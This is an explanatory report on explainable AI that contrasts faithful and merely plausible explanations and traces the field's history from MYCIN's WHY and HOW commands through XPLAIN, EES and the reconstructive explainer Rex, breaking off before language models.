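# Explaining what AI systems conclude: what counts as an explanation and how explanations have been generated, from MYCIN to language models

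## What it means to explain a machine's answer

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why an automated system reached its conclusion. The system may follow rules that specialists wrote by hand, as did MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, or it may have learned patterns from data, like the neural networks behind today's language models. Work on explanation flourished alongside the hand-written systems, slowed, and picked up again in the 2010s. By then, people had begun using trained models to help make decisions about credit, medicine and criminal sentencing, although not even the models' builders could say how a model arrived at a given answer. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 explanation methods for models that process language, which are only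 one part of the field.

"Explainability" has no settled technical meaning, as Lyu and colleagues complain. In this report, an explanation is an answer, in a form a person can read, to the question of why a system gave a particular output. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation, also treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. But people can mean quite different things by "why."

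### Three questions inside "why"

Suppose a hospital's software recommends an antibiotic and the doctor asks why. She may want to know what made the software recommend it for this patient, how the software works in general, or why the drug is the right one medically.

An answer to the medical question is a justification, a reason why a step or conclusion is correct in the world, whether or not the system used that reason. Miller likewise says that a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone made it. For example, software with a programming error might recommend the same antibiotic for every patient, and for some of them it would be the right drug. Pharmacology would justify the recommendation for those patients but would have played no part in producing it.

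Knowing how a system works in general does not by itself explain why it produced a particular output. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the system's overall behaviour global. Lyu and colleagues warn against assuming that a model uses all the information it contains. For example, a translation model may encode a sentence's grammatical structure in its internal state without relying on it to translate.

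The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, pointed out that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because somebody designed them that way for a reason. Software is also designed, so both questions have answers, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

### One decision, four accounts

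A lender's program approves an applicant if her income is high and, in addition, either her credit record is clean or she has a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if she does not. This applicant has all three, and the program approves her. She asks why, and might receive any of these:

| What the applicant receives | Kind of account | Does it match what produced the approval? | Can she follow it? |
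|---|---|---|---|
| "Income high: yes. Credit record clean: yes. Approve." | Trace | Yes | Yes |
| "If your income had not been high, we would have refused you." | Counterfactual explanation | Yes, but it covers only part of the rule | Yes |
| "We approved you because of your long employment history." | Plausible but false story | No | Yes |
| A printout of every weight in a network that computes the rule | Complete but unreadable record | Yes | No |

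A trace is a record of the steps a program executed to produce its output. This one doesn't include the guarantor because many programs evaluate an "or" from left to right and stop at the first condition that holds. If the programmer had written the two conditions in the other order, the trace would have included the guarantor and left out the credit record, but the lender would still have approved the same people. A trace accurately records one run of one program, including details that don't affect the outcome of any application.

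The counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For this applicant, that change is losing her high income. Losing only her clean credit record or only her guarantor would not change the decision, because either one is enough for approval when combined with her income. Losing both would lead to a rejection, but that requires two changes rather than one. The counterfactual therefore omits the credit record, although the trace includes it.

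Whether her clean record was a cause of the approval depends on what counts as a cause. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that, in Miller's informal summary, has three conditions. The outcome and the candidate cause must both have occurred; the outcome would not have occurred if the candidate had had other values; and the candidate must contain nothing irrelevant. High income meets all three conditions by itself. The clean record and the guarantor each fail the second condition alone, but together they meet all three. Her record is therefore only part of a cause, which is a problem for any method that gives each input a score for its contribution.

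The lender's rule can easily be written as a table of weights, with 2 points for a high income, 1 for a clean record, 1 for a guarantor, and approval at 3 points or more. The table gives the same decision as the rule in all eight possible cases, but this takes a moment to check because the table no longer shows the "and" and the "or". A trained network could compute the same decisions with thousands of weights. A full printout of those weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant, and by the definition above it would not count as an explanation.

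The explanation that cites employment history has the opposite problem, because it is plausible but not faithful. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what produced the output, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, whatever produced the output. Lenders often care about steady jobs, so the explanation is convincing, but this program has no input for employment. Lyu and colleagues regard plausible but unfaithful explanations as dangerous. They cite work on predicting credit, college acceptance and reoffending in which an unfaithful explanation could hide a model's reliance on race or gender and leave users believing that the model was harmless.

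The employment story is also post-hoc, meaning a separate procedure generated it after the output. That alone is not a flaw. The counterfactual is true, and it may be post-hoc too, if a second program found it by re-running the rule on altered applications. Anyone can check an explanation against a rule this short, but researchers still dispute how to test faithfulness when nobody can read the rule.

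### People explaining their own choices

People also give plausible reasons that had little to do with what they did. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passers-by took part in what was presented as a consumer survey and judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

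Their theory of where the reasons come from matters more than the stocking result itself. They argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. Knit, sheerness and weave sound like reasons for liking stockings, while a place on a table does not. If the theory is right, a stranger who hears the situation described should give the same reasons.

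Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job, in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she was good-looking or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other participants guessed the effects without seeing the file. Across the four qualities, the readers' reports and these outsiders' guesses correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. On intelligence, both groups were nearly right, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the true effects. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports had weak or negative correlations with the true effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it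 is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the case.

The stocking study alone does not support all the conclusions that later writers have drawn from it. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. They also conceded that position may have been a necessary but not sufficient cause, in which case some of the other reasons people gave would have been partly right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics are criticising the wrong thing, because the experiment bears on the psychological causes of a decision process, while introspection concerns the process itself.

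There is also newer evidence that people can accurately report how they make choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute. A person's reported weights correlated with the weights calculated from their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The choosers' reports were also more accurate than the estimates of observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accuracy, so the reports pass Nisbett and Wilson's test.

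People can sometimes report how they chose, at least when they are weighing listed attributes. But a fluent and sincere reason is weak evidence that they have done so. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* describes a type of experiment in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes presents the rejected face as the one they picked, and they go on to explain why it is more attractive. Their explanation cannot be the reason they chose that face, because they did not choose it.

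### What listeners want

Explanations also have an audience, and Miller argues that most AI researchers had relied on their own intuitions about what that audience considers a good explanation. His review found, first, that people ask contrastive questions, of the form "Why did this happen rather than that?" Philosophers call "this" the fact and "that" the foil. Suppose the approved applicant compares herself with a neighbour who has a clean record and a guarantor but a low income. The answer is her income. If she instead compares herself with a colleague who earns as much as she does but has a bad record and no guarantor, the answer lies in the record and the guarantor. The foil has changed, although the decision and the rule are the same. People often leave the foil unspoken, so whoever answers has to guess it.

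People are also selective about the causes they cite. Denis Hilton, a psychologist on whom Miller draws heavily, mapped the causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash and found over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention only a handful. They tend to pick what is abnormal. People say the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a necessary cause also explains an event better than one of several interchangeable causes. In the lender's rule, this would favour income.

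People also fit their explanations to the listener. In an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. They chose causes they thought the partner did not already know, and changed the explanation when the partner's knowledge changed.

Each of these habits leaves something out. An applicant who hears "because your income is high" has a short, true and relevant answer. She may then encourage a friend with a high income, a bad record and no guarantor to apply, and the lender will turn the friend down. A complete answer would have prevented that, but it would have given her more to read and remember. Miller describes an experiment in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct and how complete a song recommender's explanations were. Explanations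 that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate picture of the recommender but offered less benefit for the effort they took. Correct but incomplete ones were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Kulesza advised making explanations sound and complete without overwhelming anyone, but the last aim plainly conflicts with the other two.

The preference for neat answers can also conflict with the truth. Tania Lombrozo described a patient with several symptoms, and many people chose a single disease that accounted for all of them even when the figures they were given made a combination of separate diseases more likely. Miller suggests that when the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely explanation that the user finds more convincing may sometimes be better. This puts plausibility ahead of faithfulness, and whether that is acceptable depends on what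 the explanation is for.

### What explanations are for

Sacrificing faithfulness for plausibility is bad for debugging. Lyu and colleagues give the example of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some performed decently when they received only the second sentence, so the test material must have contained clues to the answers. A faithful explanation could expose a model's reliance on those clues, while a plausible one about how a careful reader would compare the two sentences would hide it.

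Trust is more awkward, because increasing users' trust is a separate aim from helping them trust the system only when they should. A loan officer, for example, needs to know when to disbelieve the program. But Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that users sometimes accept a model's decision just because it comes with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's content.

Someone who wants to contest a decision may need several kinds of answer. The friend whom the lender turned down can learn from a counterfactual that finding a guarantor would have been enough to get the loan. If his credit record contains a mistake, he also needs to know that the record counted against him. If he thinks the rule is unfair, he needs the lender's justification for it, which no trace of the program will contain.

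Miller describes learning as the primary function of explanation, and it is the only purpose for which an unfaithful account may be good enough. A medical student can learn from a correct justification that the diagnostic program never used. But a customer trying to learn how the lender's program behaves needs a faithful account. If the explanation cited her long employment history, she would expect the program to approve other people with steady jobs, but it would reject those with low incomes.

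## The 1970s: reading back the rules that fired

The trace of the lender's program fits on one line because the program has only one rule. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed it to help doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose antibiotics. A printout of every rule that ran would have been too long to be much use to a doctor, so the Stanford group let doctors ask about one step at a time, and the program printed, in English, the rule behind that step.

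### Rules, goals and weights

A MYCIN rule consists of conditions and a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that began as a 1977 paper, uses Rule 009 as an example. Under this rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a staining test that divides bacteria into two groups), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria.

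The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 measuring how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. A factor of +1 means definitely true, −1 means definitely false, and 0 means either no evidence or evidence that cancels out, according to the teaching notes *Certainty Factor Meaning*. The team first tried to treat these numbers as probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter from the project, describes how they came to reject a purely probabilistic reading.

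MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, a method known as backward chaining. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that drew conclusions about identity. If a condition depended on something still unknown, such as the organism's family, finding that out became a new goal with its own list of rules. When it had no rules for a goal, as with the gram stain, it asked the doctor. The lender's program stopped at the first condition that was good enough, but MYCIN gathered all the evidence it could. Several rules might therefore bear on one conclusion, so MYCIN needed a way to combine them.

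The arithmetic is easy to do by hand. *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, an extension to MYCIN, includes a consultation in which two rules bear on whether an organism is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. Rule 027 supports this at 0.8 and Rule 033 counts against it at 0.2, so the combined factor is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Rule 037 can then use that result. Its conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, and that the patient did not catch it in hospital. Under the rules in Lacher's *Stanford Certainty factor Algebra*, conditions joined by "and" are only as certain as the least certain of them. If the other three conditions are certain, with factors of 1, the combined factor is therefore 0.6. Multiplying this by Rule 037's own factor of 0.8 gives 0.48, which is how strongly the rule supports the conclusion that the organism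 belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. Further rules in favour of a conclusion raise the total. In one of Scott and colleagues' examples, the total for *E. coli* rose from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74 as three rules fired.

### WHY and HOW

While it worked, MYCIN kept a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node represented a goal and listed any question MYCIN asked, any rules it tried, and why any of those rules failed. If checking a rule's conditions created a new goal, MYCIN placed that goal below the one it had been pursuing when it tried the rule.

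To show a rule to a doctor, MYCIN also had to translate it. Its rules were written in LISP, a programming language, and the first condition of Rule 009 is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. CNTXT stands for whichever organism MYCIN is considering, and SAME is one of about 60 primitives, the basic functions used to build every rule. Each primitive had a template with blanks, and each medical property had a stored English phrase. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives the phrase for an organism's identity as "the identity of *", where the organism's name replaced the asterisk. For the condition above, MYCIN filled the blanks and printed "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". The English was clumsy, but an expert who added a rule made from existing primitives did not have to write an explanation for it.

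Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. Because "why" can mean several things, MYCIN first prints its interpretation, that she wants to know why the answer is important. It then prints Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is evidence at 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The reason for the question is that the doctor's answer determines whether this rule applies.

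She types WHY again and moves up one goal. MYCIN is trying to determine the organism's family so that it can identify the organism itself using Rule 003. That rule compares the organism with known members of the family and supports, with a certainty factor of 0.9, any that have the same need for oxygen.

HOW goes down the tree. Each line of MYCIN's answers is numbered, and the doctor types HOW 1.3 to find out how it established that the organism is facultative. The reply cites Rule 027, which in this consultation gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). She then asks about line 1.1, the gram stain. No rule produced that fact, so the chain ends with the reply "You said so" and the number of the question, 11, at which she had entered the result.

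Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, which MYCIN matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of some 1,400 words. Some were the contrastive questions that Miller found people ask. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN named Rule 033 as the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. When the doctor asked about Rule 033, MYCIN replied that the rule required a round organism. It had already established that this one was not round, so it had never tried the rule.

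### From debugging command to doctor's tool

Explanation was an early goal of the project but not its original focus. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's retrospective, Shortliffe added a command called RULE to help with debugging. It displayed the LISP code of the rule MYCIN was evaluating when it asked a question. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that the same rule in English would give a doctor a partial justification for the question. By the time of their first journal article in 1973, typing RULE printed the rule in English, which was the only explanation MYCIN could give.

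An essay by Gorry, published at about the same time, persuaded the Stanford researchers to go further. Gorry belonged to an MIT group whose program gave advice on kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but he argued that experts could use and improve such a program only if it showed them the steps and facts in its deductions, so that they could correct mistakes. Showing one rule at a time did not meet that standard. Randall Davis, who had since joined the Stanford project, changed the command's name to WHY, built the history tree so that a doctor could keep asking WHY, and added the command HOW.

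Davis's work grew into TEIRESIAS, a program for helping medical experts to correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a session in which an expert rejects MYCIN's conclusion that an organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which had produced the conclusion, and prompts him to say whether it is correct. He thinks it is, but says that its first condition, that the organism's family is unknown, should have been false. TEIRESIAS then shows him two rules that could have identified the family and marks the condition that stopped each one. He agrees that neither rule should have applied, so a rule must be missing, and he types one in. TEIRESIAS at first mistranslates his two lines of English into four conditions, which he has to correct. Davis had created the fault himself by deleting an existing rule. The session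 therefore shows that an explanation can lead an expert to a gap in the rules, but not how often experts would find gaps that nobody had planted.

TEIRESIAS also let the user choose how much detail to see. Typing WHY 4 instead of WHY moved the explanation four-tenths of the way to the top of the tree in a single answer. The program measured the distance covered by each rule as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A definition has a CF of 1, so it added no distance, while weaker rules added more. *Explanation* concedes that the formula has no formal justification, because certainty factors are not probabilities. The formula also ignored what the user already knew, so a rule counted the same for a student who had never seen it as for a specialist who found it obvious.

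### What doctors said they wanted

The group did not formally test its belief that doctors wanted explanations until 1980. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, by Teach and Shortliffe, reports on questionnaires from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who received the questionnaire but had not registered for the course.

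The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, with an average of 1.42, ahead of a portable system that doctors could use anywhere, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came second from last, at −0.45. That demand was for perfection, so its low rating doesn't mean that doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, provided they could also question it.

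More than half of the sample had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and the rest came from around the same medical centre. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians. That caution is better founded than the claim in their recommendations that there was no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. The survey also asked only what doctors wanted, and did not test whether explanations helped them make better decisions.

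One recommendation was that a system should justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms, which is a demand for plausibility.

### How faithful the explanations were

The designers of TEIRESIAS already had to choose between plausibility and faithfulness. *Explanation* ranks accuracy, its word for faithfulness, above comprehensibility, and describes the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to follow. The designers resisted because they wanted a tool that would work for debugging.

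MYCIN's explanations were largely faithful because the rule interpreter, which applied the rules, and the routine that translated them into English worked from the same LISP code. If an expert changed a rule's factor from 0.8 to 0.5, the conclusion and the explanation would both change. The history tree also recorded what MYCIN tried as it tried it. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, their shoppers had to guess at plausible causes, but MYCIN could look up which rules it had used. It could not have invented anything like the lender's story about employment history, because no such story was in its rules.

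But a doctor who read only the answer to WHY could still overestimate the evidence. In the consultation where the evidence for "facultative" was only 0.6, WHY listed that condition as already established and printed Rule 037's factor of 0.8. Both statements described the rule accurately, but by the arithmetic above, the rule would contribute no more than 0.48. HOW would have shown the 0.6 if the doctor had asked.

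Some of MYCIN's behaviour also came from outside the rules. *Explanation* gives the example of drug selection, where complex LISP code did much of the minimising of the number of drugs and their side effects. TEIRESIAS could not explain that code. Experts had also ordered the conditions in some rules so that MYCIN would pursue certain facts first. The printed rule showed the order but not that it was deliberate. MYCIN also could not explain why a rule was medically true, a gap that William Clancey and William Swartout later criticised.

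The designers' task was easier because their program's steps already resembled medical reasoning. *Explanation* suggests that the same approach would probably not work for a program that diagnosed patients by calculating probabilities with Bayes' theorem, since a list of its calculations would mean little to most doctors. It concludes that programmers could not add explanations to a finished system and had to plan for them from the start.

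Scott and colleagues acknowledge that even MYCIN's explanation program could read the rules but not the interpreter that applied them. They list three ways to supply knowledge of the interpreter: the program could read the interpreter's code, it could use a stored description, or programmers could build what they knew into the program itself. The team chose the third and wrote a set of routines called specialists, each of which answered one type of question and incorporated a programmer's understanding of the relevant part of the interpreter.

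One specialist explained why MYCIN had not tried to find something out. When a doctor asked why MYCIN had not needed to know whether an organism was a contaminant, the specialist listed the six rules that would have used the information and reported that none had succeeded. It took the results of the rules from the history tree, but the programmer had supplied the assumption that MYCIN looks for a fact only when a rule requires it.

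Suppose someone later changed the interpreter to stop looking for evidence once any answer reached 0.9. The specialist would keep giving the old kind of reason unless someone rewrote it too. The doctor would still see real rules and an accurate record of which ones had succeeded, but she would see no sign that MYCIN had stopped looking.

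## 1979 to 1995: supplying reasons the program did not contain

One of MYCIN's rules barred tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight. William Clancey joined the Stanford project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay asking why this rule was so difficult to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands could not help because they could only print the rule and the goals around it.

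In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) gives the missing reason as a chain of causes. The drug collects in a child's developing bones and discolours the teeth. This is an undesirable change in the body, so doctors should avoid the drug. MYCIN could prescribe correctly without this reasoning. The steps between the child's age and the decision are the same for every patient, so a program gains nothing by repeating them. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) makes the same point with a recipe, which a cook can follow successfully without knowing why it includes baking powder.

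Clancey doubted that the experts had reasoned through these steps and then left them out of the rules. When researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Others produced reasons so slowly and tentatively that they did not seem to be reporting steps they had consciously taken. Collecting experts' justifications was therefore not the same as recording how they reasoned. A justification could also be wrong and still be useful. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Research had discredited that account, but Clancey thought it still helped students remember the rule.

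### What a rule leaves out

Clancey ran into the problem when he built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students with MYCIN's rules. He divided the knowledge that the rules lacked into support, structure and strategy. His main example was Rule 543, which applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial, and the patient is taking steroids. The rule suggests *E. coli*, with a certainty factor of 0.4, and two other bacteria.

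Support is the medical reason the rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. Structure is the set of categories that connect one rule to others. Steroid use is one of several conditions that make a patient a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences, and the three bacteria are all gram-negative rods. MYCIN had so little of this structure that its rules did not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider and when. A doctor might ask about steroids as part of a search for factors that widen the range of possible causes.

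An explanation of MYCIN's strategy could easily have been false. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. Anyone with medical training could have written a sensible reason for that sequence, but that reason would not have explained why MYCIN followed it. By contrast, an author who put the condition "age is greater than 17" before "the patient is an alcoholic" did so to stop MYCIN from asking whether a small child drank.

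Clancey responded with NEOMYCIN, a redesign under way by autumn 1979. It stated the diagnostic strategy in general rules, separate from the medical facts. Wick notes in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (1994) that Clancey's later explanation system could answer WHY and HOW questions about strategy. Those answers could be faithful because the strategic rules determined the program's next step.

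Support for the rules was harder to build in. Clancey describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, reproduces and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. Readers had to supply the remaining steps.

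Clancey argued against having MYCIN reason through this story to reach its diagnosis, because doctors cannot confirm every step and often work out how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it. The story therefore stayed outside MYCIN's reasoning. It might be a good justification, but MYCIN would have reached the same conclusion if the story had been wrong.

A justification also has no natural stopping point. The tetracycline chain could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey observed that people stop asking why once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as the fact that nobody wants black teeth, so they are judging the explanation by its plausibility.

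By 1993 Clancey no longer thought of support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He wrote that people can rationalise for or against a rule in any number of ways, and that when someone changed the program, it would be more useful to record what was wrong with the previous version.

### XPLAIN: a program that records why it wrote another

William Swartout, then at MIT, tried to capture the reasons behind a program while someone was using them to write it. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Pauker, Silverman and Gorry had built there. Digitalis drugs strengthen and steady the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not much larger than the useful one, so the program reduced the dose for patients who were likely to be sensitive to it.

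Swartout had first generated the Advisor's explanations by translating its code into English, much as the Stanford group had done. For high calcium, the program printed that if the blood level was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. This cut the dose by a quarter, but the program could not explain why calcium mattered.

In spring 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and put their questions to him aloud. Some asked how the program calculated something, which translating its code could answer, and some did not understand a question it had asked. Others wanted to know the reason for what it did. When one user asked why the program was making a temporary reduction, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. He answered from his own knowledge,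 because the program's code did not contain this reason.

Swartout's solution, described in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have a program write the Advisor and record the decisions it made in doing so. People first supplied two bodies of knowledge. One, the domain model, contained medical facts as causes and effects, but no instructions about treatment. For example, too much digitalis, too much calcium and too little potassium each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

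The instructions came from domain principles. One of these had the goal of anticipating drug toxicity. Its pattern matched any finding in the domain model that causes a dangerous change that a higher dose of the drug also causes. Its general method was to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and otherwise maintain it. The principle did not mention calcium or potassium, so people could reuse it for other drugs by supplying a different domain model.

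The automatic programmer, called the Writer, started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into more specific goals. For the goal of anticipating toxicity, it selected the principle above and searched the domain model for the pattern. High calcium and low potassium both matched, so it made a copy of the method for each and placed the copies below the goal. It continued until it reached operations the computer could execute directly. This produced a tree Swartout called the refinement structure, with the finished program at the bottom and the goals that led to each part above it.

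For a patient with both problems, the Writer used another principle, which allowed two reductions if neither problem caused the other and their effects were at least additive. Without the first condition, the Advisor might reduce the dose twice for a single underlying cause. The principle also required each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below one, since repeated subtraction could have produced a negative dose.

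When the finished Advisor asked for a patient's calcium level, the doctor could type "why?". XPLAIN found the current step in the refinement structure, skipping steps the developers had marked as computer bookkeeping. It printed the goal above the step, which was to anticipate digitalis toxicity. Next it retrieved the pattern that had led the Writer to create the step and filled in what had matched, to explain that high calcium, like digitalis, increases automaticity. It then printed the step itself, which was to reduce the dose if calcium was high. If XPLAIN had already explained potassium, it shortened the answer and pointed out the similarity.

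These explanations justified reducing the dose, but not the size of the reduction. In one of Swartout's examples, the patient's calcium level is 13 and the threshold is 11, so the Advisor multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The causal links in the domain model had no numerical weights, and XPLAIN asked the developer for any constants it needed. Its record therefore contained no medical reason for choosing 0.8 instead of the old program's 0.75.

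Having to state the reasons exposed a mistake in the old Advisor. It had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another source of sensitivity to digitalis and set a factor of 0.67 for it. While preparing the domain model, Swartout's team realised that myxedema did not meet the requirement for additive effects. They found in the medical literature that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the patient excretes the drug. A looser justification, such as that thyroid disease makes digitalis more dangerous, would have sounded plausible without exposing the mistake.

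XPLAIN's justifications were faithful to how the program was created. The running Advisor did not use automaticity when it reduced a dose, but the Writer had used the link between calcium and automaticity to create that step. Deleting the link and running the Writer again would remove both the step and its justification. By contrast, deleting the infection story from Clancey's explanation program would not change any of MYCIN's diagnoses.

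Swartout was nevertheless willing to give up some accuracy for teaching. A newer version of the Advisor reduced the dose by an amount that depended on the patient's potassium level, whereas the old one made a fixed reduction whenever the level was below a threshold. He suggested that XPLAIN could describe the simpler method first, as a "white lie", and then explain what the program really did.

### Explanations planned to persuade

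The Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework turned this approach into a general tool for building expert systems. Developers described the subject and the problem-solving strategy in abstract terms, and EES compiled the working rules from these descriptions. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) reports that EES had been used to build systems for diagnosing faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for helping physicians treat cardiac intensive care patients.

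They list nine requirements for an explanation facility, beginning with "fidelity", their word for faithfulness to the system's knowledge and reasoning. This requirement rules out text that a programmer wrote in advance, because nobody can guarantee that it will stay accurate as the program changes. The facility must generate its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. Most of the other requirements concern conversation. For example, the facility should answer follow-up questions, take account of what the user already knows, and be able to explain something another way if the first explanation fails.

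Their example comes from the Program Enhancement Advisor, an EES system that suggests improvements to programs written in Common Lisp. It recommends replacing the command `(SETQ X 1)` with `(SETF X 1)`. Both give X the value 1, so the user needs a reason to bother. The explanation facility starts with the goal that the user should adopt the change and builds a plan for achieving it:

1. It recommends the replacement and sets itself the further goal of persuading the user.
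2. To persuade the user, it looks for a connection between the replacement and an aim they share, which is to make the program easier to maintain.
3. It chooses to contrast the two commands. The system knows of many differences between them, but selects the one that bears on maintenance: SETQ assigns values only to simple variables, while SETF also works on generalized variables.
4. Its record of the user's knowledge indicates that "generalized variable" will be unfamiliar, so it adds a definition: a storage location that any access function can name.

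The result is four sentences of English. The facility also keeps the plan, including the assumptions it made and the alternatives it could have chosen. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, use such records to interpret follow-up questions and clarify explanations a user misunderstood.

Generating text from the system's own knowledge prevents one kind of unfaithfulness, citing facts or rules the system does not have, but it does not determine which facts the explanation includes. In this example the selection seems harmless, because the difference in generality is relevant to the recommendation. But a planner with the goal of persuading someone could produce a one-sided explanation in which every sentence was true. To prevent this, the fidelity requirement would also need to cover what the planner leaves out.

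Developers had a more practical objection to EES. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues wrote in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that developers had been slow to adopt it because it required them to describe their knowledge more abstractly than they needed to solve the problem, and the only obvious benefit was to the explanations. The myxedema error suggests that this underestimates the value of the extra work, but developers had to do that work before seeing any benefit. Explanation was also easy to neglect. Barzilay and colleagues mention a popular 1994 textbook on expert systems that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction and does not mention explanation again in the remaining 600 pages.

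### Rex: a second route to the same conclusion

Michael Wick and William Thompson avoided this burden by separating the explanation from the program's reasoning. *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) treats explaining a conclusion as a complex problem in its own right. They thought a good explanation often has to reorganise the program's reasoning substantially and draw on further knowledge of the subject. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they also complain that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. Wick extended this criticism to XPLAIN, although he called its explanations excellent.

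Their approach, Rex (reconstructive explainer), leaves the expert system unchanged. After the system reaches a conclusion, a second reasoner with its own knowledge of the subject searches for a causal chain from the input data to that conclusion. Wick calls the system's original path the line of reasoning and the new one the line of explanation. The second reasoner can use parts of the original path, but it may connect them differently and add information that the expert system lacked.

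Suppose a program diagnoses an *E. coli* infection by adding up a dozen weak pieces of evidence. A reconstructive explainer might ignore the totals and cite the patient's recent bowel surgery, which can allow gut bacteria into the blood. A doctor would find this easier to follow than the arithmetic, and the surgery might even have caused the infection. But it would not explain the program's diagnosis if the program had given the surgery no weight.

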